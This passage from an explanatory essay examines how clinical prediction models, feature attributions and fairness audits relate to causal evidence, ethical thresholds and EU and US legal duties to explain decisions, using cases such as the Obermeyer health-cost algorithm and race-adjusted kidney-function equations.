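Huynh and colleagues do not call the 15.3-point estimate the effect of an intervention. Nobody can give or remove metabolic syndrome except by changing its components, and the survey measured everything at about the same time, so liver disease may have come first. The study also had almost nobody to compare statin users with, since 223 of the 760 people with the syndrome took statins but only 1 of the 546 without it did. Leaving statins out of the adjustment halved the estimate to 7.8 points. The difference was only 0.1 points when the outcome was liver stiffness measured by a scan, which, unlike the blood-based score, isn't calculated using age. Huynh and colleagues conclude that the high ranks of glucose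 and waist size "motivate rather than justify" treatment aimed at those components.

### Emulated trials and risks under a stated treatment

A better way to use records is to emulate a trial. Researchers write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, which treatments it would compare and when follow-up would start. They then select and analyse the records as if that trial had taken place. The lung cancer study that tested looser entry rules used this method.

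Starting follow-up when treatment is assigned prevents an error that can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose 100 patients arrive at a hospital and 20 die on the first day. On the second day, doctors give a useless drug to 40 of the 80 survivors, chosen at random, and 10% of both the treated and untreated survivors later die. Comparing everyone who received the drug with everyone who didn't gives death rates of 4 in 40 (10%) and 24 in 60 (40%). The drug seems to save lives because patients had to survive the first day to receive it, a problem known as immortal time bias. If follow-up starts on the second day, the death rate is 10% in both groups.

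Emulation can't correct for a confounder that nobody recorded. If doctors had chosen the 40 patients because they looked stronger, the comparison would still be unfair even with follow-up starting on the second day.

Researchers can use the same methods to build a model that predicts a patient's risk under each possible treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that models meant to guide treatment should predict these risks, and that the usual ways of handling treatment don't produce such predictions.

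If developers ignore the drug in the simulated hospital, for example, their model predicts a 31% risk for a severely ill patient, because 90% of such patients received the drug. A doctor who mistook this for the risk without treatment, which is 40%, would underestimate that risk by 9 percentage points. Doctors in the United Kingdom face a similar problem with QRISK3, which predicts the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and helps them decide whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started taking during follow-up, so some patients may appear to be at low risk partly because similar people later took statins.

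A model built only from treated patients doesn't help someone decide whether to treat, because it includes no data on what happens to patients without the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to support the decision to start it.

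Predicting risks under a stated treatment is harder than ordinary prediction. According to Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, it relies on strong assumptions that researchers can't test, and treatments that change over time add to the difficulty. For instance, doctors adjust vasopressors as blood pressure changes, but the previous dose has already affected blood pressure. Researchers need repeated measurements of both dose and blood pressure, and statistical methods designed for this problem. The predictions are also hard to check, because no patient's record contains her outcome both with and without the treatment.

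### Randomized trials of treatments

A randomized trial removes the need to record every confounder. If chance decides who gets the drug, patients who are frailer or sicker than their records suggest are about equally likely to be in either group. The difference between the groups' death rates then estimates the drug's effect, and researchers can check a model by comparing its predictions for each treatment with the outcomes of the patients assigned to it.

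Trials are usually too small to establish effects for narrow groups of patients. Suppose researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting the effects in the simulated hospital:

| Patients in the trial | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 9.2% | about 1,900 |
| Severe only | 40% | 30% | about 350 |
| Mild only | 5% | 4% | about 6,700 |

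A trial that enrolled 1,900 patients per group could justify the claim that the drug lowers deaths on average. It would include enough severely ill patients to estimate their benefit reasonably well, but a doctor would probably still be unsure whether mildly ill patients benefit at all. For them, she would have to rely on the average, other trials, or what she knows about how the drug works. Strict entry rules can make the benefit even harder to judge if they would have excluded her patient as too old or too ill.

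### How an accurate model can lead to worse care

Even a good trial of a treatment doesn't show that doctors will use it better with a prediction model. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can predict accurately and still harm patients once doctors act on it. Their example is radiotherapy to relieve the symptoms of advanced lung cancer. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, but patients who have them also die sooner, so a doctor might wrongly conclude that these patients won't live long enough to benefit.

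Suppose a hospital has been treating everyone, and these invented figures are correct:

| Tumour | Patients | Alive at six months with radiotherapy | Alive at six months without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |

A model trained on the hospital's records predicts survival of 70% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones, and both predictions are accurate. The average prediction is 55%, so an attribution for a patient with a fast-growing tumour correctly assigns −15 points to the growth rate. To spare people side effects, the hospital now reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival. The number alive at six months falls from 110 to 90, because the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the only patients whose lives it prolonged. The attribution makes this mistake easier to defend, since fast growth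 does shorten survival.

Checking the model's AUC afterwards would suggest an improvement, because the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 as the gap in survival between the two groups widens. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this can happen even with a single yes-or-no feature. Their simulations produced harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. The proofs assume that the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody, so they don't show how common the problem is in ordinary practice.

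In the radiotherapy example, comparing predicted with actual survival would have given a warning, since the model still predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model whose predicted risks are correct both before and after doctors start using it hasn't improved anyone's outcome. Either the treatments stayed the same or they changed only for patients on whom they have no effect.

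A useful model can therefore appear to fail. Suppose 100 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. Doctors use a model to find the first group and give them a drug that halves their risk. Fifteen people avoid a heart attack, but the model's prediction of 30% is now double the actual risk, and its AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only the accuracy of its models would keep the radiotherapy model and withdraw this one.

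A harmful rule can also prevent doctors from discovering that it is wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, including patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's records wouldn't show the improvement, because no such patient would be receiving ECMO.

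### Trials of model-guided care

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps is to randomize access to it. In a cluster trial, researchers randomly choose groups of clinicians to receive the model's predictions while other groups work as usual, then compare patient outcomes between the two arms. In the radiotherapy example, six-month survival would be 45% with the model and 55% without it, so a large enough trial would clearly show the harm that the AUC did not show.

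Sarah Rossetti and colleagues tested the CONCERN Early Warning System in a year-long cluster trial published in April 2025. The system looks for signs that hospital nurses are worried about a patient. It produces a new risk score every hour, using features such as how often and when nurses assess the patient, according to Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays in 74 clinical units. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that patients whose care teams used the system had a 35.6% lower risk of death and 11.2% shorter stays. The reduction in deaths is relative, so a risk of 2% would fall to about 1.3%.

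This is a strong reason for similar hospitals to use the system, but it doesn't support a causal reading of any feature. Suppose an attribution shows that four extra checks overnight raised a patient's predicted risk by 6 points. The checks matter because the nurse has noticed something. They aren't making the patient ill, and telling the nurse to stop them would be dangerous. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which describes the system's design, cites evidence that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before a patient's vital signs change. So a feature can be a good reason to see a patient without being a cause of her decline.

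The trial also tested the score together with everything clinicians did in response. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomized trials, notes that the benefit of surveillance may depend on the whole process, from collecting data to treating the patient, not just on the algorithm's accuracy. A hospital with the same software but too few nurses to respond to its warnings might see no benefit.

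Results for other warning systems are weaker. *The effect of early warning scoring systems on adverse outcome*, a review of studies in surgical patients, found significantly lower mortality in three studies and no significant difference in five. All three were non-randomized and had a serious or critical risk of bias. The two randomized studies found no significant difference, but they may have been too small to detect a benefit, because few surgical patients die. If mortality is 1%, a trial needs about 22,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.75%, and more if it randomizes whole wards.

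Researchers could also use a cluster trial to test attributions. Some wards would receive risk scores alone, others the same scores with attributions, and the rest would continue as usual. If patients did equally well whether or not the scores came with attributions, the hospital could justify using the model but would have no evidence that the attributions improved care.

### Predictions that don't need causal features

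Many useful predictions make no causal claim about the features, as the example of the nurses' extra checks shows. Seyedsalehi and colleagues defend such predictions against other psychiatrists' claim that non-causal models may be futile or even harmful. They argue that a doctor can use a model to find people at high risk and then offer them a treatment already known to work on average. One of their examples is OxMIV, which estimates the risk that someone with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. A high score could prompt a fuller assessment, more frequent appointments or help with drug problems.

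The argument works well when a treatment reduces everyone's risk by a similar proportion. If it prevents a fifth of bad outcomes, it lowers a 30% risk by 6 percentage points and a 5% risk by 1 point. Offering it to people at high risk first prevents the most harm, whichever features the model uses. In the radiotherapy example, however, the patients with the worst predicted survival were the ones who benefited from treatment, and the hospital withheld it from them. A doctor therefore needs evidence about how the benefit varies with predicted risk.

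The predicted outcome also has to be something the doctor wants to prevent. Some covid-19 models predicted "death or admission to intensive care" as a single outcome. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* points out that a patient may get a high score because doctors used to give people like her priority for intensive care, even if she is in no immediate danger of dying. Monitoring her more closely because of that score would partly repeat the earlier doctors' priorities.

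Adding care for patients at high risk is also safer than withdrawing it from those at low risk. Patients whose risk is high under current care may need more care, while those at low risk may be so because of the care they receive, as pneumonia patients with asthma were. So even if a model's predictions justify an extra visit from a nurse, they may not justify sending a patient home.

Closer monitoring also needs causal evidence, because it helps only if staff find treatable problems and respond in time. Researchers can test whether monitoring helps without showing that changing a feature would help. For the patient with a predicted risk of 28%, a trial showing that hourly checks helped similar patients would be a good reason to check her every hour.

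## Fairness audits and value judgments: the evidence for an ethical reason

A trial might show that hourly checks help patients like the one with a predicted risk of 28%, but a nurse who checks her every hour has less time for other patients. Someone has to judge whether her benefit justifies giving them less care. Before they see any patient's prediction, developers and hospitals also make ethical choices about which outcome the model predicts, which features it can use, how high a risk must be before anyone acts, and how to weigh mistakes that affect some groups more than others. An attribution divides the resulting prediction among the model's features, and it would be just as accurate if those choices were bad.

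### The threshold for acting

Suppose that treating a patient who doesn't need it does an amount of harm H, and that failing to treat a patient who does need it does an amount of harm B. If her risk is p, treating her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, and leaving her untreated has an expected cost of p × B. Treatment is the better choice when the second cost is larger, which is when:

p > H / (H + B)

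For the patient with a risk of 28%, the decision depends on how bad each mistake would be.

| H | B | Threshold | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of not treating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.72 | 2.52 | treat |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.72 | 0.56 | don't treat |

The attribution is the same in both rows. The decision changes only because a missed case counts as nine times as bad as a needless treatment in the first row and twice as bad in the second.

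The formula assumes that the treatment works, so B should include only the harm that treatment would prevent. If it prevents a quarter of the harm in the first row, B falls from 9 to 2.25 and the threshold rises to 31%. A doctor with the same values would then not treat this patient. The risk p also has to be the patient's risk without treatment, which an ordinary prediction model doesn't estimate. So even people whose disagreement about the threshold is purely ethical need causal evidence to settle what to do.

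The formula can also be used to infer the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. A hospital that treats patients above a 20% threshold is acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as a needless treatment, even if no one there has discussed it. Patients might disagree with that ratio and with each other. Someone who dreads the side effects could reasonably want a higher threshold than her doctor does.

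### Errors in different groups

A single threshold can also disadvantage one group relative to another, even if the predictions are equally accurate for both. Suppose a model estimates every patient's risk as either 10% or 40%, these estimates are correct in both groups, and the hospital treats everyone above 33%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 10% risk | 100 | 180 |
| Patients with a 40% risk | 100 | 20 |
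| Patients who need treatment | 50 | 26 |
| Of these, left untreated | 10 (20%) | 18 (69%) |
| Patients who don't need treatment | 150 | 174 |
| Of these, treated | 60 (40%) | 12 (7%) |

The model is calibrated in both groups, meaning that its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. But it fails equalized odds, a test that requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*).

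The hospital could help more of the people in group B who need treatment by treating some who have a 10% risk, but it would then leave people in group A with the same risk untreated. Treating everyone would avoid this conflict but raise the number of people treated unnecessarily from 72 to 324. Otherwise, the hospital has to choose between making the same decision for people with the same risk and giving everyone who needs treatment an equal chance of getting it. Dividing a patient's 40% risk among her features doesn't help with that choice.

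Auditors also need enough patients to measure the errors. If a model misses 6 of the 20 true cases in a small group, its miss rate there is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 52%. With an interval that wide, auditors can't tell whether the group is worse off than a large one with a miss rate of 20%. Failing to find a disparity in a small group is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Ferrara finds that standard audits often raise false alarms about small groups and overlook real disparities in large ones. In the thesis, Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to a group's size and calculates the smallest disparity that an audit of each group could detect.

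### Health costs in place of health needs

One of the best-known fairness audits in medicine traced racial bias to the outcome that developers had chosen to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that American health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as support from dedicated nurses. At the hospital studied, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enroll others above the 55th.

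The software didn't use race as a feature. It used insurance records to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. They cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted costs correctly would underestimate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several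 reasons for the lower costs, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

Accurate attributions could miss this fault. Suppose, for example, that a model predicts next year's cost as $1,000, plus half of last year's cost, plus $1,000 for each chronic condition. The average patient cost $8,000 last year and has one condition, so the baseline is $6,000.

| | Last year's cost | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Share of last year's cost | Share of conditions |
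|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | $12,000 | 4 | $11,000 | +$2,000 | +$3,000 |
| Patient 2 | $10,000 | 5 | $11,000 | +$1,000 | +$4,000 |

Patient 2 is sicker but received less care last year, so the two patients have the same score. Their attributions are exactly right, because they divide each patient's predicted cost among the model's inputs. A careful reader might notice the share for past spending and ask whether spending is a good measure of illness. To answer that, she would need to compare the scores with other measures of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients' diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure.

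They then trained three new models, again without using race, that differed only in the outcome they predicted. For each model, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
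| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. It also identified fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues consider cost a reasonable choice on its face, and the table quantifies the trade-off.

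The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same features and training method but had the model predict an index that combined cost and health instead of cost alone. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

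Doctors' judgement corrected little of the original problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

This is strong evidence that the choice of outcome was unfair to Black patients, if the purpose was to help the sickest. It is weaker evidence about who should receive the extra care, because the audit didn't test health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most. As in the radiotherapy example, the people at highest risk may not be the ones whom treatment helps.

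### Race in kidney-function equations

Leaving race out of the health-cost software didn't prevent unfairness. Equations for kidney function raised the opposite problem, because they explicitly included race. Doctors use them to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how quickly the kidneys filter blood. The usual inputs are age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A higher eGFR indicates healthier kidneys.

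In 1999, researchers modified one of these equations so that Black patients received a higher eGFR than other people with the same measurements. AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that they relied on some studies with few Black participants and on a false theory about creatinine. The adjustment mattered because patients in the United States can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. Suppose a Black patient has an eGFR of 18 before the adjustment, and the adjustment adds 16%. Her eGFR becomes 20.9, so she can't start building up waiting time until her kidneys get worse. Compared with a non-Black patient with the same results, the attribution for race would be +2.9. That attribution would describe the equation accurately and give us a good reason to ask whether the adjustment belonged there.

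The case for keeping the race adjustment is that studies had found higher average creatinine levels in people of African ancestry. If this difference exists between people whose kidneys work equally well, an equation that ignores it will make some healthy Black patients look ill. Doctors could then order needless tests or reduce doses of useful drugs. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine opposes removing the adjustment, according to *Urological impact of race-free estimated glomerular filtration rate equations*.

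One argument for removing race, given in the same article, is that "Black" and "non-Black" are too crude to represent the world's ethnic diversity. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* adds that race is a social category rather than a stand-in for biology, and that overestimating Black patients' kidney function may have delayed specialist care and transplants. Researchers have also developed race-free equations that use cystatin C, another substance in the blood, alone or with creatinine, so deleting race from the old equation was not the only alternative to keeping it.

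Part of this dispute is about facts, such as which equation comes closest to directly measured kidney function in each group. The rest is about whether it is worse to overestimate kidney function, which can delay a transplant, or to underestimate it, which can lead to needless treatment. People who agree about the size of both errors may still disagree about which is worse.

In 2022, the American transplant network required hospitals to use race-free equations for new patients on the waiting list. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that this did not help Black patients already on the list. So from January 2023, hospitals had to search old records for Black patients whose eGFR had been above 20 under the old equation but would have been 20 or less without the race adjustment. The network backdated these patients' waiting time to the date of that eGFR test.

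Researchers found that 21,119 candidates were credited with a median of 1.7 more years of waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*. AP reports that 7,484 of them received a kidney during the study. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the policy began, then levelled off. The rate for other candidates didn't change significantly.

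A doctor commenting on the study took this to suggest that the policy hadn't harmed other groups. That may be right, but the total number of transplants was rising at the time, which could have hidden some harm. When kidneys are scarce, moving one person up the list moves someone else down. The study measures the effect of returning lost waiting time, so it doesn't show which equation estimates kidney function best, or whether removing race improves Black patients' health in general.

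Even the correction reached people unevenly. Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit, and the study's leader told AP that some hospitals may have had more resources than others to search for old tests. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that of 274 eligible patients at one hospital, 109 gained time, 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, and nine had died. A hospital that audited only the new equation would have found no adjustment for race and missed how unevenly the correction reached patients.

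Elsewhere in medicine, a growing number of specialties and institutions have also moved away from tools that use race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

### What an attribution for race proves

If race isn't a feature, it can't receive an attribution, but other features may carry much of the same information. The health-cost software treated Black patients unfairly through their past spending. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) note that a parole model that ignores ethnicity but counts previous offences may still reflect racial bias in policing. They argue that since most data are biased in some way, developers who try to remove every biased feature may have none left.

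A large attribution for race doesn't prove unfairness either. Suppose the developers of the health-cost software had kept cost as the outcome but added $1,801 to every Black patient's prediction to make up for the lower spending. Race would then have a visible share of the attribution, and the scores would probably match patients' needs better. This example doesn't settle whether the law would allow such an adjustment.

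Attributions may be more informative when auditors compare them across whole groups. Ferrara points out that a model can give two groups the same average prediction while treating them differently. In this invented example, two groups of equal size apply for loans:

| | Average share of income | Average share of address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Group 2 | −10 | +10 | 0 |

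An audit of the predictions would show no difference, because the two effects cancel out. Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict each person's group from the Shapley values alone. If its predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. This test can uncover a pattern that comparing outcomes would miss, so attributions are useful for judging fairness.

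However, the test can fail a model that most people would consider fair. In Obermeyer's sample, Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.20. Suppose a model gives every patient one point per condition. Black patients will have larger attributions for their conditions on average, so the second model will be able to guess patients' race better than chance. Yet this model would direct more help to Black patients because they are sicker on average. The test detects that attributions differ between groups, and people must decide whether the difference is acceptable.

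Ferrara also describes an audit that looks for differences in a model's predictions between people who have the same legitimate features. A model would not fail this audit for predicting more illness in a group that is sicker. But someone must first decide which features are legitimate. If auditors had accepted all the insurance records as legitimate in the health-cost case, they would have found no differences, because the score depended only on those records.

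Developers who want to conceal discrimination can also deceive audits that rely on attributions.

### Counterfactual explanations as evidence

Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, argues that some explanations can help justify a decision. He begins with the case of Joseph, a Californian. Bank of America refused him a credit card despite his excellent credit score of 820. The bank's letter cited a second score from a company called SageStream, and Joseph couldn't get a satisfactory explanation of it. Leben thinks people in Joseph's position mainly want to know whether the decision was fair, and that counterfactual explanations can provide two kinds of evidence about this.

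Positive evidence identifies a change within the person's control that would have led to a better result, such as paying off $2,000 of debt. The evidence is weaker if the change is harder to make, for example if the person would also have had to change careers. Negative evidence shows that changing an irrelevant characteristic, such as gender, would not have led to a better result. Both kinds of evidence depend on liberal egalitarianism, the ethical theory that, outside certain basic entitlements, people should fare worse than others only because of things they could control.

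Leben argues that SHAP and LIME don't provide this evidence. They may indicate that income counted heavily against an applicant without showing how much more the applicant needed. This is consistent with the theorem that models with the same attribution can respond in opposite ways to a change. Leben also denies that lenders owe people advice about the future. For Leben, "You would have been approved with fewer late payments" is evidence that a refusal was fair, even though nobody can undo a late payment.

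Leben gives explanations an ethical role that Babic and colleagues largely deny, but his argument works better for loans than for medicine. A patient can't choose her age or how well her kidneys work, and few people would think it unfair to treat her sooner because she is sicker. Leben accepts that emergency care should depend on need rather than merit. He also mentions an alternative standard, under which a feature must be relevant to the purpose of the decision. That standard suits medicine better, but a counterfactual can't establish which features are relevant. It also can't justify the lender's choice of threshold.

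Critics whom Leben cites also object that race isn't a single trait that an analyst can change while leaving the rest of a person's life the same. The health-cost software was unfair, but a test that changed only a patient's race would have left the score the same and so seemed to provide good negative evidence. Leben replies that such tests actually vary the features that most closely predict race, and so provide evidence about that whole set of features. This helps only if the auditor varies the right ones. Raising last year's spending would increase the score, but changing the patient's address might not affect it.

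A causal diagram can make the test more demanding. Kusner and Loftus recommend a version called counterfactual fairness, in which the auditor changes the characteristic and everything it influences. If being Black leads to less access to care, and so to lower spending, then changing race also changes past spending and the score. This would expose the fault in the software, but only if the auditor had drawn an arrow from race to spending. Since data alone usually can't show which arrows to draw, Kusner and Loftus also recommend experiments. For instance, researchers could send doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. They caution that these experiments may underestimate discrimination, since few aspects of discrimination are as easy to change as a name.

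Finally, a lender can give every applicant good evidence and still leave large differences between groups. Leben cites 2019 figures that put median wealth at about $24,000 for Black families in the United States and $188,000 for White families. A lender that considered only wealth would approve White applicants far more often, even if changing an applicant's race never changed a decision. Leben offers several ways to handle the conflict, such as comparing approval rates only among equally qualified people, but doesn't choose between them. Those who think lenders should help repair past injustice will want more than his two kinds of evidence.

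### What an ethical justification should contain

Babic and colleagues consider a model justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. To make that case, a hospital first needs to know those benefits and harms for each group. This evidence is scarce. Of the 58 studies in the systematic review *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, only 17 examined how algorithms affect disparities. The rest dealt only with ways to reduce bias or disparities.

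The hospital also needs to compare its model with the alternatives, which include changing the threshold, predicting a different outcome, or not using a model at all. Suppose it has these invented results for a treatment that works equally well in two groups:

| Option | Missed cases, group 1 | Missed cases, group 2 | Needless treatments | Total cost if H = 1, B = 9 | Total cost if H = 1, B = 2 |
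|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 40 | 80 | 300 | 1,380 | 540 |
| Same model, lower threshold | 20 | 50 | 600 | 1,230 | 740 |
| Model trained on a better outcome | 45 | 50 | 320 | 1,175 | 510 |

The third option does the least total harm under both sets of values, and it nearly closes the gap between the groups. But it misses five more cases in group 1 than the current model does. The hospital might defend it by arguing that it prevents more harm overall and shares the remaining harm more equally. Someone in group 1 could reply that a change meant to help others shouldn't leave her group worse off, and that the second option helps both groups. The hospital would then have to explain why 280 fewer needless treatments are worth 25 more missed cases. If it thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, the 25 missed cases are as bad as 225 needless treatments, which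 is less than 280, so its choice is consistent with its values. If it thinks a missed case is twelve times as bad, the second option is better.

The justification should therefore state the values of H and B, the principle for comparing groups, and who approved them. Kusner and Loftus recommend that developers work with the people an algorithm is likely to affect. In the kidney case, a task force of two professional bodies recommended race-free equations and the national transplant network adopted them, so people who disagreed knew which organizations had made the decision. A patient in group 1 who objects to the hospital's new model would also need to know who made the decision.

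## Legal duties to give reasons for a prediction or decision

The patient in group 1 can ask who approved the hospital's new model and why, but the hospital might not answer unless a law requires it to. Some laws in the European Union and the United States require organizations to account for decisions made with a model's help. What counts as a reason varies among these laws. It can be a description of how the model reached its result, something a person could change to get a better result, or something a doctor could check.

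### A refusal over ten euros a month

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The words "an explanation of the decision" appear only in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself. Researchers long disagreed about whether a right to explanation existed.

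The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to a court in Vienna, this information made her credit standing look very good, so it couldn't explain the refusal.

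The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

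The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one, but the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

### Whether an attribution would satisfy the Court

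An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the formula, and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. Those values would resemble a feature attribution. The Court of Justice held that the formula alone would not be enough, but it didn't say whether a list of values would be.

An accurate list would help CK see which data counted, and she might notice a wrong address or date of birth. It would be less useful for finding out what would have changed the result, which is the kind of information the Court suggested. The theorem on recourse shows why an attribution can't be relied on for this, but the agency can find out by rerunning the model with different data.

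LIME may also fail to meet the requirement to describe what the agency "actually applied". If its simple formula fits the model poorly, the explanation describes a procedure the agency didn't use. The ruling doesn't mention LIME or SHAP, so national courts will have to decide how much approximation to accept.

The Court wrote that people can't fully use their right to contest a decision unless they understand "the reasons which led to that decision". Such reasons explain the decision but may not justify it. The expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of data the agency might have used. If the agency truthfully told CK that her sex had lowered her score, it might meet its duty to explain and also give her good grounds for a discrimination claim.

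The GDPR's right has limited reach in medicine because doctors usually make the final decision. Tajouri and colleagues note that fully automated decisions are relatively rare. However, an earlier ruling widened the category. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A hospital that almost always followed a model's ranking might be in a similar position, though the ruling concerned contracts rather than medical care. Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, including health data, by requiring explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, along with safeguards.

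These provisions could change. Proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The AI Act's right to explanation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person has the final say. Under the current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that made the decision must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

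Article 86 covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. Many clinical models fall outside it.

| System | Does Article 86 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, except to detect fraud | Yes |
| Risk assessment and pricing for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes |
| A public authority's check on who is eligible for cancer screening | Yes |
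| A search for people who need preventive care, with no check on eligibility | Not as an eligibility system |
| A medical device that needs outside assessment | Only if Annex III also lists its use |

The first three entries follow the wording of the list in Statewatch's *Annex I*. The two on prevention come from examples by the AI Act Service Desk, which treats the search as outside the eligibility category unless someone uses the results to prioritize people. The last entry reflects the Act's two routes to high-risk status. Medical devices come under the product-safety route, as *High Risk AI Systems* explains, whereas Article 86 refers only to Annex III.

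A model that predicts death after surgery could therefore be a high-risk medical device without patients having a right to an explanation under Article 86. Using a similar model to rank emergency patients for treatment could give them that right. The boundary isn't settled; the European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2027 as the deadline for the final version.

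Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A working document from the Council of the European Union, written while the delay was still a proposal, says that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. On that reading, which no court has yet tested, patients and borrowers can't use their right under Article 86 before December 2027.

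The Act will apply to a system already on the market by that date only if its design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, organizations have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged triage system from 2026 without owing its patients this explanation.

### Explanation, accountability and justification

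Tajouri and colleagues observe that the GDPR and the AI Act call for explanations, but that neither law defines "explanation" or explicitly requires a justification. They add that the AI Act does refer to accountability, which is closely related to justification.

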